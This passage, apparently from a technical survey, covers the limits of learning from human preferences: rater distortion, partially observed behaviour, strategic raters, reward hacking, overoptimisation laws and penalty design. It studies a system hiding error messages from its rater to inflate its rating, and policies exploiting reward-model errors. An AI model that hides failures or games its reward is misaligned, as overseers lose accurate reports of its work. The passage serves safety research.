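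Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does worse than it has to, especially when the new policy must stay close to a reference policy. Suppose β is 10 and one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. On average, A is worth 500 times as much as B. But if the data almost always compare A or B with C, then A wins 0.022% of its comparisons and B wins 0.025%, so B gets a higher reward than A. This error does no harm if the system can choose C, which gets the highest reward. But if the reference policy almost never produces C and the KL limit keeps C rare in the new policy, RLHF puts nearly all the probability on B. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion grows exponentially with β.

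Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by looking for a von Neumann winner within the KL limit, without fitting a reward. The proof that it achieves the best possible distortion, D, is short. Let U(x) be the average utility of x across people. Because the sigmoid is steepest at zero,

P(x chosen over y) − ½ ≤ β · ( U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y) ), where ℓ = (sigmoid(β) − ½)/β

The same inequality holds for policies. A von Neumann winner wins at least half its comparisons with every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so the right-hand side cannot be negative. This means the best policy's average utility is at most D = 1/(4ℓ) times the winner's. The bound gives no guarantee if people always pick the better run, as in the earlier overtaking example, because that corresponds to an infinite β.

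A system can do well on average and still do badly for some people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the system give different answers to users depending on which groups they belong to, and the groups may overlap. Their algorithm achieves the bound D for every group at once, compared with the best single policy for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the distortion for that group approaches 1. In the college example, the system could mention the grant to low-income students and not to others.

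The groups must be listed before training starts, and the system must have data on who belongs to each. The error for a group depends on how many of its members answered, so reaching a given error for a group with 1% of users takes about a hundred times as many comparisons in total as reaching it for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. They also prove that no method can improve on D if the system's information about users is unrelated to their preferences.

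### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a single rater with stable preferences can give misleading answers if they don't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the rater sees a record, forms a belief about what happened, and compares outcomes by their expected reward under that belief. If data is unlimited and each outcome always produces the same record, RLHF then finds the policy with the highest apparent value, which is how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

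In their example, a system installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. The system can add a command that hides error messages, so if the CUDA installation fails, the log looks the same as if the system had never tried it. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely.

| What happened | True reward | What the log shows | Reward as the rater sees it |
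|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers installed, CUDA not tried | 1 | Drivers installed | −2 |
| Both installed | 11 | Both installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Drivers installed | −2 |

If the CUDA installation works half the time, trying it with errors visible has a true value and an apparent value of 3.5. Hiding errors lowers the true value to 3 but raises the apparent value to 4.5, so RLHF trains the system to hide them. More comparisons only make the estimate of 4.5 more precise.

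A rater's suspicion can remove the incentive to hide errors, but it can also make RLHF favor a worse policy. In this example, hiding errors no longer improves the rating once the rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure with probability above 5/6. Now suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so it is best not to try, and the rater's suspicion is 90%. Not trying is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4 because they suspect a hidden failure. Trying with errors visible is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the system to attempt the installation even though not trying is better, because an attempt with errors visible shows the rater that no failure is hidden.

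Lang and colleagues call the first kind of failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that when RLHF's optimal policy and the truly best policy each fail the other's test, RLHF's policy must show at least one of these failures. The reason is simple accounting:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If a policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy, the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The theorem does not require the system to intend to mislead.

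A learner that knew the rater's beliefs could try to correct for them, but this doesn't always work. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system was set to hide errors. If the rater thinks these two cases are equally likely, the learner can infer only the average of the two rewards from the rater's answers. The true reward is 11 in both cases, but rewards of −9 for a success without error hiding and 31 for a success with it fit the answers equally well, and would encourage hiding. When Lang and colleagues gave a learner the correct beliefs of a simulated rater, it still learned to hide errors in the example where installation works half the time. In three other cases it found the best policy where ordinary RLHF had not, though they attribute one of these successes to luck.

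If no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward. This result is more forgiving than those for discount factors and environment models in the previous section. But the error in the reward can be many times larger than the error in the beliefs when different rewards would produce nearly the same answers.

Nobody can write down a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes a belief by which features the rater thinks are present, and how strongly. Examples of features are "CUDA works" and "the system hid an error". The reward is a weighted sum of these features. The learner can determine the reward of every possible sequence of events if the rater's beliefs about different records vary enough to cover every possible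 combination of features. For example, if one record convinces the rater that CUDA works and another convinces them that CUDA works and that the system hid an error, the difference between the two judgements gives the weight on hiding errors.

Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features people use, either. They prove that a substitute model is enough if it can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but the proposal is preliminary and includes no experiments.

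### Errors in an unknown share of cases

Raters may be reliable on most questions and biased on a few, such as medical questions where the wrong answer sounds more reassuring. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, analyses this case for a learner with a limited number of queries. A share α of contexts is "hard". There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which action is better in the hard contexts, and choosing for the wrong world costs γ. Labels in hard contexts lean one way by ε, and labels elsewhere are coin tosses. Gaikwad proves that after n queries, the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

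(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is 11% of γ after 1,000 queries and falls to 1% only after about 4,000. Ninety-nine percent of the queries are wasted because they concern contexts that provide no information about the difference.

If a flag marks the hard contexts, the learner can ask only about those and follow the majority answer. Gaikwad shows that ln(γ/η)/(2ε²) answers are enough to reduce the loss to η, which is 231 answers for a loss of 1% of γ. The flag saves human labour, but the learner still has to go through about 23,000 contexts to find that many hard ones.

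The upper bound also requires more than a flag that marks raters as unreliable. By Gaikwad's definition, labels in hard contexts favour the better action 60% of the time in one world and 40% of the time in the other. With two actions, A and B, this means A gets 60% of the votes in both worlds, in the first because it is better and in the second because raters are biased against B, the better action. The learner therefore cannot distinguish the worlds, even with the flag and any number of answers. The lower bound still holds but is too optimistic, since the loss never falls. The majority test works only if the learner also knows which way the raters lean. For example, if it knows that they usually get a certain kind of question wrong, it can reverse their answers.

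### Several imperfect sources

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows when errors cancel across many people, experts and AI raters judging the same outcomes. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the learner's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy and say which was better. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's behaviour may differ from an ideal rater's, but the differences for any one source add up to at most ω over the K episodes.

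Regret here measures the lost probability that an ideal rater prefers the learner's behaviour to the reference. If the transition probabilities are known, then apart from logarithms and a factor for the number of features, Shi and colleagues' method has regret of at most order

√(K/M) + ω

With K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 10, this is 50 + 10. Going from 4 sources to 100 reduces the first term to 10 but leaves the second unchanged, because all the sources may be wrong in the same direction. The method gives less weight to episodes where its estimate is uncertain, since a few wrong answers could distort the estimate most there. Ignoring the errors can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard optimistic method has regret of order ω√K, which is 1,000 with these numbers. If the method must also learn the transition probabilities, its bound has another term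 of order √K, which extra sources do not reduce.

In this example, ω = 10 allows an average deviation of 0.1 percentage points per episode. If raters are off by 5 points in every episode, ω is 500 and grows in proportion to K, so the average loss is not guaranteed to shrink however long learning continues. The result is therefore useful when errors are rare or fade as raters gain experience, but it offers little protection if raters have a lasting preference for confident answers.

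The lower bound shows that a loss of order ω is unavoidable. Suppose an ideal rater would prefer one of two actions to the reference slightly more than half the time, by a margin of ω/K, and the other exactly half the time. If all sources answer by coin toss, they stay within the limit, but the learner cannot find out which action is better. It picks the wrong one about half the time and loses about ω/2 in total. Perfect raters who found both actions no better than the reference would give the same answers, so ω cannot be estimated from the labels. The method needs an upper limit on ω from somewhere else, and the guarantee no longer applies if the true value is higher.

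Shi and colleagues also review results on corrupted labels. Mandal and colleagues (2024) give guarantees for fixed datasets with sufficient coverage in which at most a share ε of the comparisons is corrupt. Bukharin and colleagues (2024) treat corrupt comparisons as outliers and require the number of outliers to grow more slowly than the dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) correct for labels that flip at random.

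A limit on the share of corrupt answers protects less than it seems to. If someone can change any 5% of the answers, a recorded majority of 53% could reflect a true share anywhere from 48% to 58%, however large the dataset is. The corrupt answers could also all concern one topic, so if 5% of the comparisons are about medicine, every one of them could be wrong without exceeding the limit.

### Raters who answer strategically

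Raters who know how their answers will be used may have a reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can manipulate the Borda count this way. In the example with three responses, the system learns to prefer B, although 60% of raters like A best. If those raters all claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls from 1.4 to 0.8 and C's rises to 1.0, so A wins with 1.2. Here the lie produces the response with the highest average value, but a group whose favourite is bad for everyone else can use the same trick.

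A different voting rule would not remove the problem in general. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three options can win, every deterministic voting rule either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes lets someone get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Avoiding both outcomes requires further assumptions about what people want.

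Suppose three raters are choosing how long answers should be. Their ideal lengths are 100, 200 and 600 words, and each prefers a result closer to their own ideal. If the system uses the average, 300, the third rater can claim to want 1,500 words and get 600. If it uses the median, 200, no rater can gain by lying. But the median ignores how strongly people feel, so removing the incentive to lie means discarding information that the average uses.

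Shi and colleagues' bound also covers raters who lie occasionally, because the deviations can depend on what has happened so far. The total deviation must still stay within ω, and a rater with a lasting reason to lie will eventually exceed any fixed limit.

### Checking the assumptions

The guarantees need different information about how raters go wrong, and a developer can obtain only some of it.

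| Result | What it assumes about the answers | What a developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, correct order of averages | Hidden context affects every response in the same way | Whether disagreement is greater for some responses, but not how much each person cares |
| Gölz and colleagues, Nash learning | Each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities | How consistent people are on repeated questions, but not whether a utility of 1 means the same for everyone |
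| Brodkey and colleagues | The same, with groups named in advance | Who belongs to each group, but not whether the list leaves out an important one |
| Lang and colleagues, known beliefs | The rater's beliefs are known and leave no ambiguity | What raters say they think happened, on a sample of cases |
| Gaikwad, flagged contexts | Both the location and the direction of the bias are known | Only by comparison with a more reliable judgement |
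| Shi and colleagues | Total deviation stays below a known limit | Not from the labels alone |
| Mandal and colleagues | At most a known share of comparisons is corrupt | By having trusted people judge a random sample again |

Several of these checks require better judgements of the same cases, from experts with more time or from raters who can see everything the system did. An audit of 738 random comparisons, the sample size from the first section, gives a good estimate of how often raters and auditors disagree, but it is much worse at finding rare biases. If raters are always wrong about a topic that makes up 1% of comparisons, the audit will include about seven of those errors. If raters and auditors also disagree on 10% of the other comparisons for ordinary reasons, those seven will be hard to pick out among about 80 disagreements unless the auditors already suspect that topic and sample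 more of it. The audit also cannot detect mistakes that auditors and raters share.

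## What strong optimisation does to a slightly wrong reward

An error in a learned reward can determine how a system behaves when the system searches hard for high scores, even if the error is too rare for an audit to find. The same reward can be harmless under light optimisation and disastrous under strong optimisation, so its average accuracy isn't enough to show whether it is safe to use.

### Two errors that bound the regret

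Let π̂ be the policy with the highest value under r̂. Its regret, V(π*; r*) − V(π̂; r*), is the sum of three differences:

V(π*; r*) − V(π*; r̂), the amount by which r̂ underrates the best policy

V(π*; r̂) − V(π̂; r̂), which cannot be positive, because no policy beats π̂ under r̂

V(π̂; r̂) − V(π̂; r*), the amount by which r̂ overrates the chosen policy

The regret is therefore at most the reward error on the best policy's responses plus the reward error on the chosen policy's responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues base their analysis of χPO on a similar split. They measure each error relative to a response from the reference policy, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

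Training reduces neither of these errors directly, only the average error over the training data, which here means responses from the reference policy π_ref. Let ε be the root-mean-square error on those responses. Reweighting them by π/π_ref and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for any policy π that produces one response per prompt,

average error under π ≤ ε · √C(π)

where C(π) is the coverage coefficient from the section on recorded comparisons. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. A policy with a coefficient of 100 then meets an average error of at most 0.1. At a coefficient of 10,000 the limit is 1, which is no limit at all, so without coverage a small training error bounds neither part of the regret. The chosen policy is the bigger worry, because the search picks it after the errors are fixed and tends to pick one that they flatter.

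### Best-of-N selection

The simplest optimiser is best-of-N, which draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score of 1, and the reward model scores everything else correctly. The average error is 0.0001. With N = 10,000, the chance that the sample contains at least one of these worthless responses is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, in which case the system returns one. The average error of the returned response is therefore about 0.63, more than 6,000 times the error in training.

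In best-of-N sampling, the system can return a response only if it is among the N draws. Each response's probability is therefore at most N times its probability under π_ref, so the average error is also at most N times its average under π_ref.

The KL divergence grows far more slowly. If no two responses have the same score, the winner's rank, as a fraction u of the reference distribution, has density N·u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that density is

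KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 8.2 nats for N = 10,000. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. Tied scores make the divergence smaller.) A limit of 10 nats would allow this policy, although it returns worthless answers most of the time.

The table extends the example so that 1% of responses are excellent, worth just under 1, and the rest are worth about 0.

| N | Returns an excellent response | Returns a worthless top scorer | KL at most |
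|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% | 3.6 |
| 460 | 95% | 4.5% | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% | 8.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 10.5 |

The average score increases with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice a problem. The best choice is N = 460, but finding it requires knowing how common the overrated responses are.

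Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this trade-off is general. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any target policy with coverage coefficient C, the loss is at most of order

C · ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N

once N is large enough. The first term is the risk of not drawing a good response, and the second is the risk of drawing an overrated one. With the best N, the bound is of order (Cε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms, and they show that in general no choice of N improves on this dependence on ε. They also prove that no method of any kind can guarantee a loss below ¼·ε√C, and that a better method comes within a constant factor of this limit. If the squared error ε² falls in proportion to the number of comparisons, halving the loss takes eight times as many comparisons with best-of-N and four times as many with the better method.

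Best-of-N reaches the better rate when the target policy never makes a response more than about C times as likely as the reference policy does. This condition covers problems whose answers are either right or wrong, such as school mathematics, where the target policy can choose evenly among the right answers.

### Hackable rewards

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Unhackability is a very strict standard. It requires that a change of policy that improves the proxy value never makes the true value worse.

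Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. The proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the two rewards are unhackable, because losing the kitchen can at most cancel a gain in the other rooms. If the robot can also act at random, this no longer holds. Always cleaning only the attic is worth 1 under both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. The first policy is better under the proxy but worse under the true reward, so the pair is hackable.

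Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. If the system can use any randomised policy, an unhackable proxy either ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. The proof is short for a system that can also toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies:

1. Take two rewards that are unhackable and not constant. Some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
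2. Any other policy π has the same value under the first reward as a mixture that picks the best policy with some probability a. Under the second reward, it matches a mixture with probability b.
3. If a and b differ, a mixture halfway between them beats π under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable.
4. So a equals b for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

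Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help. Restricting the policies to a finite list does help, and Skalse and colleagues state that a non-trivial unhackable proxy then always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because, with only two policies, any non-constant proxy either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

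Unlike STARC distances, hackability does not measure the size of the harm. A learned reward within 0.001 of the true reward everywhere is almost certainly hackable, yet the first section's bound shows that optimising it loses very little true reward. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, since the two policies that make a reward hackable may be ones that no training run would reach. The theorem does rule out writing a deliberately narrow reward that is safe under unlimited optimisation.

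*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hackable proxies in a way that excludes harmless cases. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the situations that some base policy visits, and it is hackable if optimising it leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. Even a proxy with a very high correlation can be hackable under this definition. In the best-of-N table, the correlation is above 0.99, but a policy that always returns a top scorer earns a true reward of 0, while the reference policy earns about 0.01.

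### Leaving something out

Some proxies are wrong because they omit something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, such as clean air or free time. People want more of each one, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. If the system keeps improving the proxy until the world settles in some state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could trade some of it for more of an attribute that the proxy includes.

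They illustrate the model with a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four attributes' levels, and the proxy is the sum of the first two. No level can go below 0, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and the system shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two.

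| Stage | Levels | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first part of the optimisation helps because the starting point neglected revenue and engagement. The loss at the end is modest here because the omitted attributes cannot fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. One of those states then has the highest proxy value in the set, and giving up a little more of the omitted attribute raises the proxy further. Complete optimisation must therefore leave the set, whatever the level of utility.

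The condition fails if attributes trade off at a constant rate. If utility is a + b and the constraint is a + b ≤ 10, a system can raise a and lower b forever while utility stays at 10. The condition is plausible when the last remaining units of an attribute are the most valuable, or when each further gain takes more resources than the one before. The assumption that the proxy completely ignores an attribute is less plausible for a learned reward, which usually reflects most things that raters notice. The result fits best where raters cannot see an attribute, such as the hidden errors in the CUDA example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can still benefit if they revise the proxy at regular intervals as the state of the world changes.

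### Measured overoptimisation

In 2022, a team at OpenAI measured how true reward rises and falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against those, and checked the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

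best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on data up to N = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

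Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method doesn't carry over to the other. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It acted like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Methods without a separate reward model show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the measurements are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

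The 2022 study found no clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data supports. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K nats, no method can improve on the starting model by more than

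σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of these are relevant to a given prompt, there are about m = 2pM relevant responses. The best of m normal draws with standard deviation σ exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln m). With p = 0.01 and M = 300,000, ln m is 8.7, so raising the KL limit above 8.7 nats does not increase the gain, which is at most 4.2σ. With ten times as many comparisons, the maximum gain rises to 4.7σ.

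Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, rather than people, to score responses. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, tried best-of-N up to N = 8,192 on new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score for each amount of data. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%. This is strong evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence that the square root is right. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger reward models.

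The bound limits the gain but doesn't predict a decline. In the proof, the proxy is the expected true reward given the data. Its score is therefore right on average for every policy the search might choose, and more optimisation does no harm. The decline in the experiments comes from reward models that give confident high scores to responses they have learned little about.

### KL penalties and heavy tails

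Whether a KL penalty protects against such scores depends on how large the errors can get. If the errors on the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a policy whose KL divergence from that model is K nats can raise the average error by at most s√(2K). Raising it by 10 standard deviations would therefore take at least 50 nats.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that no such limit exists for heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that chance is 1/x². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 10 in average score for a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Producing errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses gives the same minimum gain for a divergence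 of 0.0013 nats. Almost all of the policy's responses are the same as before, so the true reward hardly changes, while the average score can be made arbitrarily high.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They acknowledge that this independence seems not to hold in practice.

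The theorem shows that harmful policies with tiny divergences exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Capping the score also removes the heavy tail. The evidence on actual reward models is mildly reassuring. The scores of two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly consistent with light tails over tens of thousands of sampled texts. A direct search for high-scoring nonsense found only extremely improbable strings with modest scores. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

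But a KL penalty isn't always enough, even when the tails are light. The best policy under the penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β). In the best-of-N table, the worthless top scorers barely outscore the excellent responses. With β = 0.1, the penalised policy gives an excellent response 99% of the time, which is better than best-of-N at any N. But if the worthless responses score 1.5 instead of 1, the policy with the same β returns them 60% of the time. Changing β doesn't solve the problem, since even the best value, about 0.15, gives excellent responses only 71% of the time. The higher score wouldn't affect best-of-N, because it uses only the order of the scores.

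### Chi-squared penalties

The regret split suggests a better penalty. The error that a policy meets is at most ε√C(π), so the penalty should grow with C(π) itself. Up to a constant, this is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, which equals ½(C(π) − 1). Suppose the system maximises the learned value minus β·C(π). The regret relative to a target with coefficient C* is then at most

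ε√C* + β(C* − C(π̂)) + ε√C(π̂)

The last term exceeds β·C(π̂) by at most ε²/(4β), however large C(π̂) is. With β = ε/(2√C*), the regret is at most 2ε√C*, a bound that doesn't depend on the coverage of the chosen policy. χPO's single-policy guarantee rests on the same argument.

The resulting policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) times the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold, or zero if the score is below the threshold. A response's probability therefore grows linearly with its score above the threshold, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the example where worthless responses score 1.5, a suitable β gives excellent responses 98.5% of the time and worthless ones 1.5%. If the worthless responses scored 10, the policy could still limit them to 9%. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a similar case with two rare responses that the data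 never include. In that case, DPO's regret shrinks exponentially more slowly than χPO's, even with the best β for each method.

Huang, Block and colleagues apply the chi-squared penalty when the system answers, without further training. Their method draws N responses, uses them to estimate the threshold, and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. Once N is large enough, drawing more responses cannot push the loss above the guaranteed level. The method needs somewhat more samples than best-of-N, on the order of 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3).

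They tested the new method on mathematics and science questions with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, both methods improved accuracy on those questions by 12 to 13%, with best-of-N slightly ahead. The new method did better in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. Its results also used the best β for each combination. Choosing β without answers to check against is harder, because the right value depends on ε and C*, which are unknown.

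*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proves a guarantee for a variant of DPO when the numbers of prompts and responses are finite. The guarantee depends only on the target's coverage.

In tasks with many steps, a penalty on changes to individual actions can miss a large change in the states a policy visits. A car that steers one degree further to the right at every moment takes almost the same actions as before but soon reaches places it never used to visit. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the chi-squared divergence between the distributions of states and actions that two policies visit. They prove that the proxy value minus such a penalty is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

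The idea follows from the correlation ρ between the two rewards. Scale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). By Cauchy–Schwarz, a new policy with coefficient C over states and actions can gain at most √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1)) from the remainder, so

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1)) ) / ρ

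With ρ = 0.9 and C = 5, a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.7 standard deviations, but a proxy gain below 0.87 standard deviations doesn't guarantee any true gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried this penalty on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and on a language model. In every case, it led to more true reward than penalties on actions did, and the chi-squared version was usually easier to tune than a KL version. The method requires training a second network to estimate the divergence, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* objects that the method optimises one fixed proxy and offers no strong guarantee for other proxies with the same correlation. The paper proposes optimising for the worst of these proxies instead.

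### What protection costs in improvement

These safeguards limit how far a policy can move from the reference policy, and they restrict excellent responses as much as overrated ones. The table shows the highest probability that a policy can give to a rare response under three limits. Each limit is loose enough for the policy to almost always give a response that the reference policy gives one time in 100.

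| Frequency under the reference policy | Best of 460 | KL of at most 5.1 nats | Coverage coefficient of at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5% | 63% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 42% | 1% |

Of the three limits, the KL limit does the least to prevent one-in-a-million outcomes, whether they are discoveries or errors. The other two nearly exclude both.

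The limits can be relaxed safely only with a more accurate reward model, which takes much more data. With ε = 0.01, the chi-squared bound of 2ε√C* guarantees a loss of at most 0.2 relative to a policy that always gives a one-in-100 response. For a one-in-a-million response, the same guarantee requires ε = 0.0001. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, reaching that accuracy takes 10,000 times as many comparisons.

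Limiting KL divergence also limits improvement, even with a perfect reward model. If rewards are normally distributed, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference policy can improve on it by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-10,000 sampling has a divergence of 8.2 nats, so it can gain at most about 4 standard deviations. A gain of 8 standard deviations needs at least 32 nats, which best-of-N would reach only with about 200 trillion samples.

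Developers can optimise further in stages by making each improved policy the new reference and collecting fresh comparisons of its responses. Each stage has its own guarantee, but the permitted losses add up, and people must be able to judge the responses at every stage.

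## Rare, irreversible and out-of-distribution failures

Almost every guarantee so far limits an average loss over prompts, runs or episodes. An average is a reasonable summary of small, frequent losses, but a poor one when the harm from a single failure outweighs the benefit of all the successes, or when the system meets situations absent from the data.

### What 3,000 clean tests allow

If a system fails with probability p on each independent use, it passes n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this probability drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.001, so 3,000 clean tests give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce about 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. A developer would need about 30 million clean tests to have the same confidence that 10 million uses will produce at most one failure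 on average.

Most of the theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, which makes this worse. Suppose a disaster is a million times as bad as a useless answer. If a good answer gets 1 and a disaster gets 0, a useless answer has to get 0.999999. A guarantee with ε = 0.001 then permits one disaster in every 1,000 uses, or a system that gives only useless answers. If the error falls as 1/√n, reducing ε from a thousandth to a millionth takes a million times as much data.

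Developers can learn more from each test by measuring how close it came to a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with the elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to a given query shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that got a safe answer once may get a dangerous one if it is asked 10,000 times. They found that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by roughly the same factor. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in a million and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 is about 1.7%.

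Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Their forecasts for the worst query were too low in 34% of cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for 70% of a set of 7,725 queries, based on the other 30%. Both methods rely on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the later ones. The 2026 experiment ensured this by splitting one set at random, but developers can't draw their test queries at random from a set that includes future users' queries.

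### When no single decision matters much

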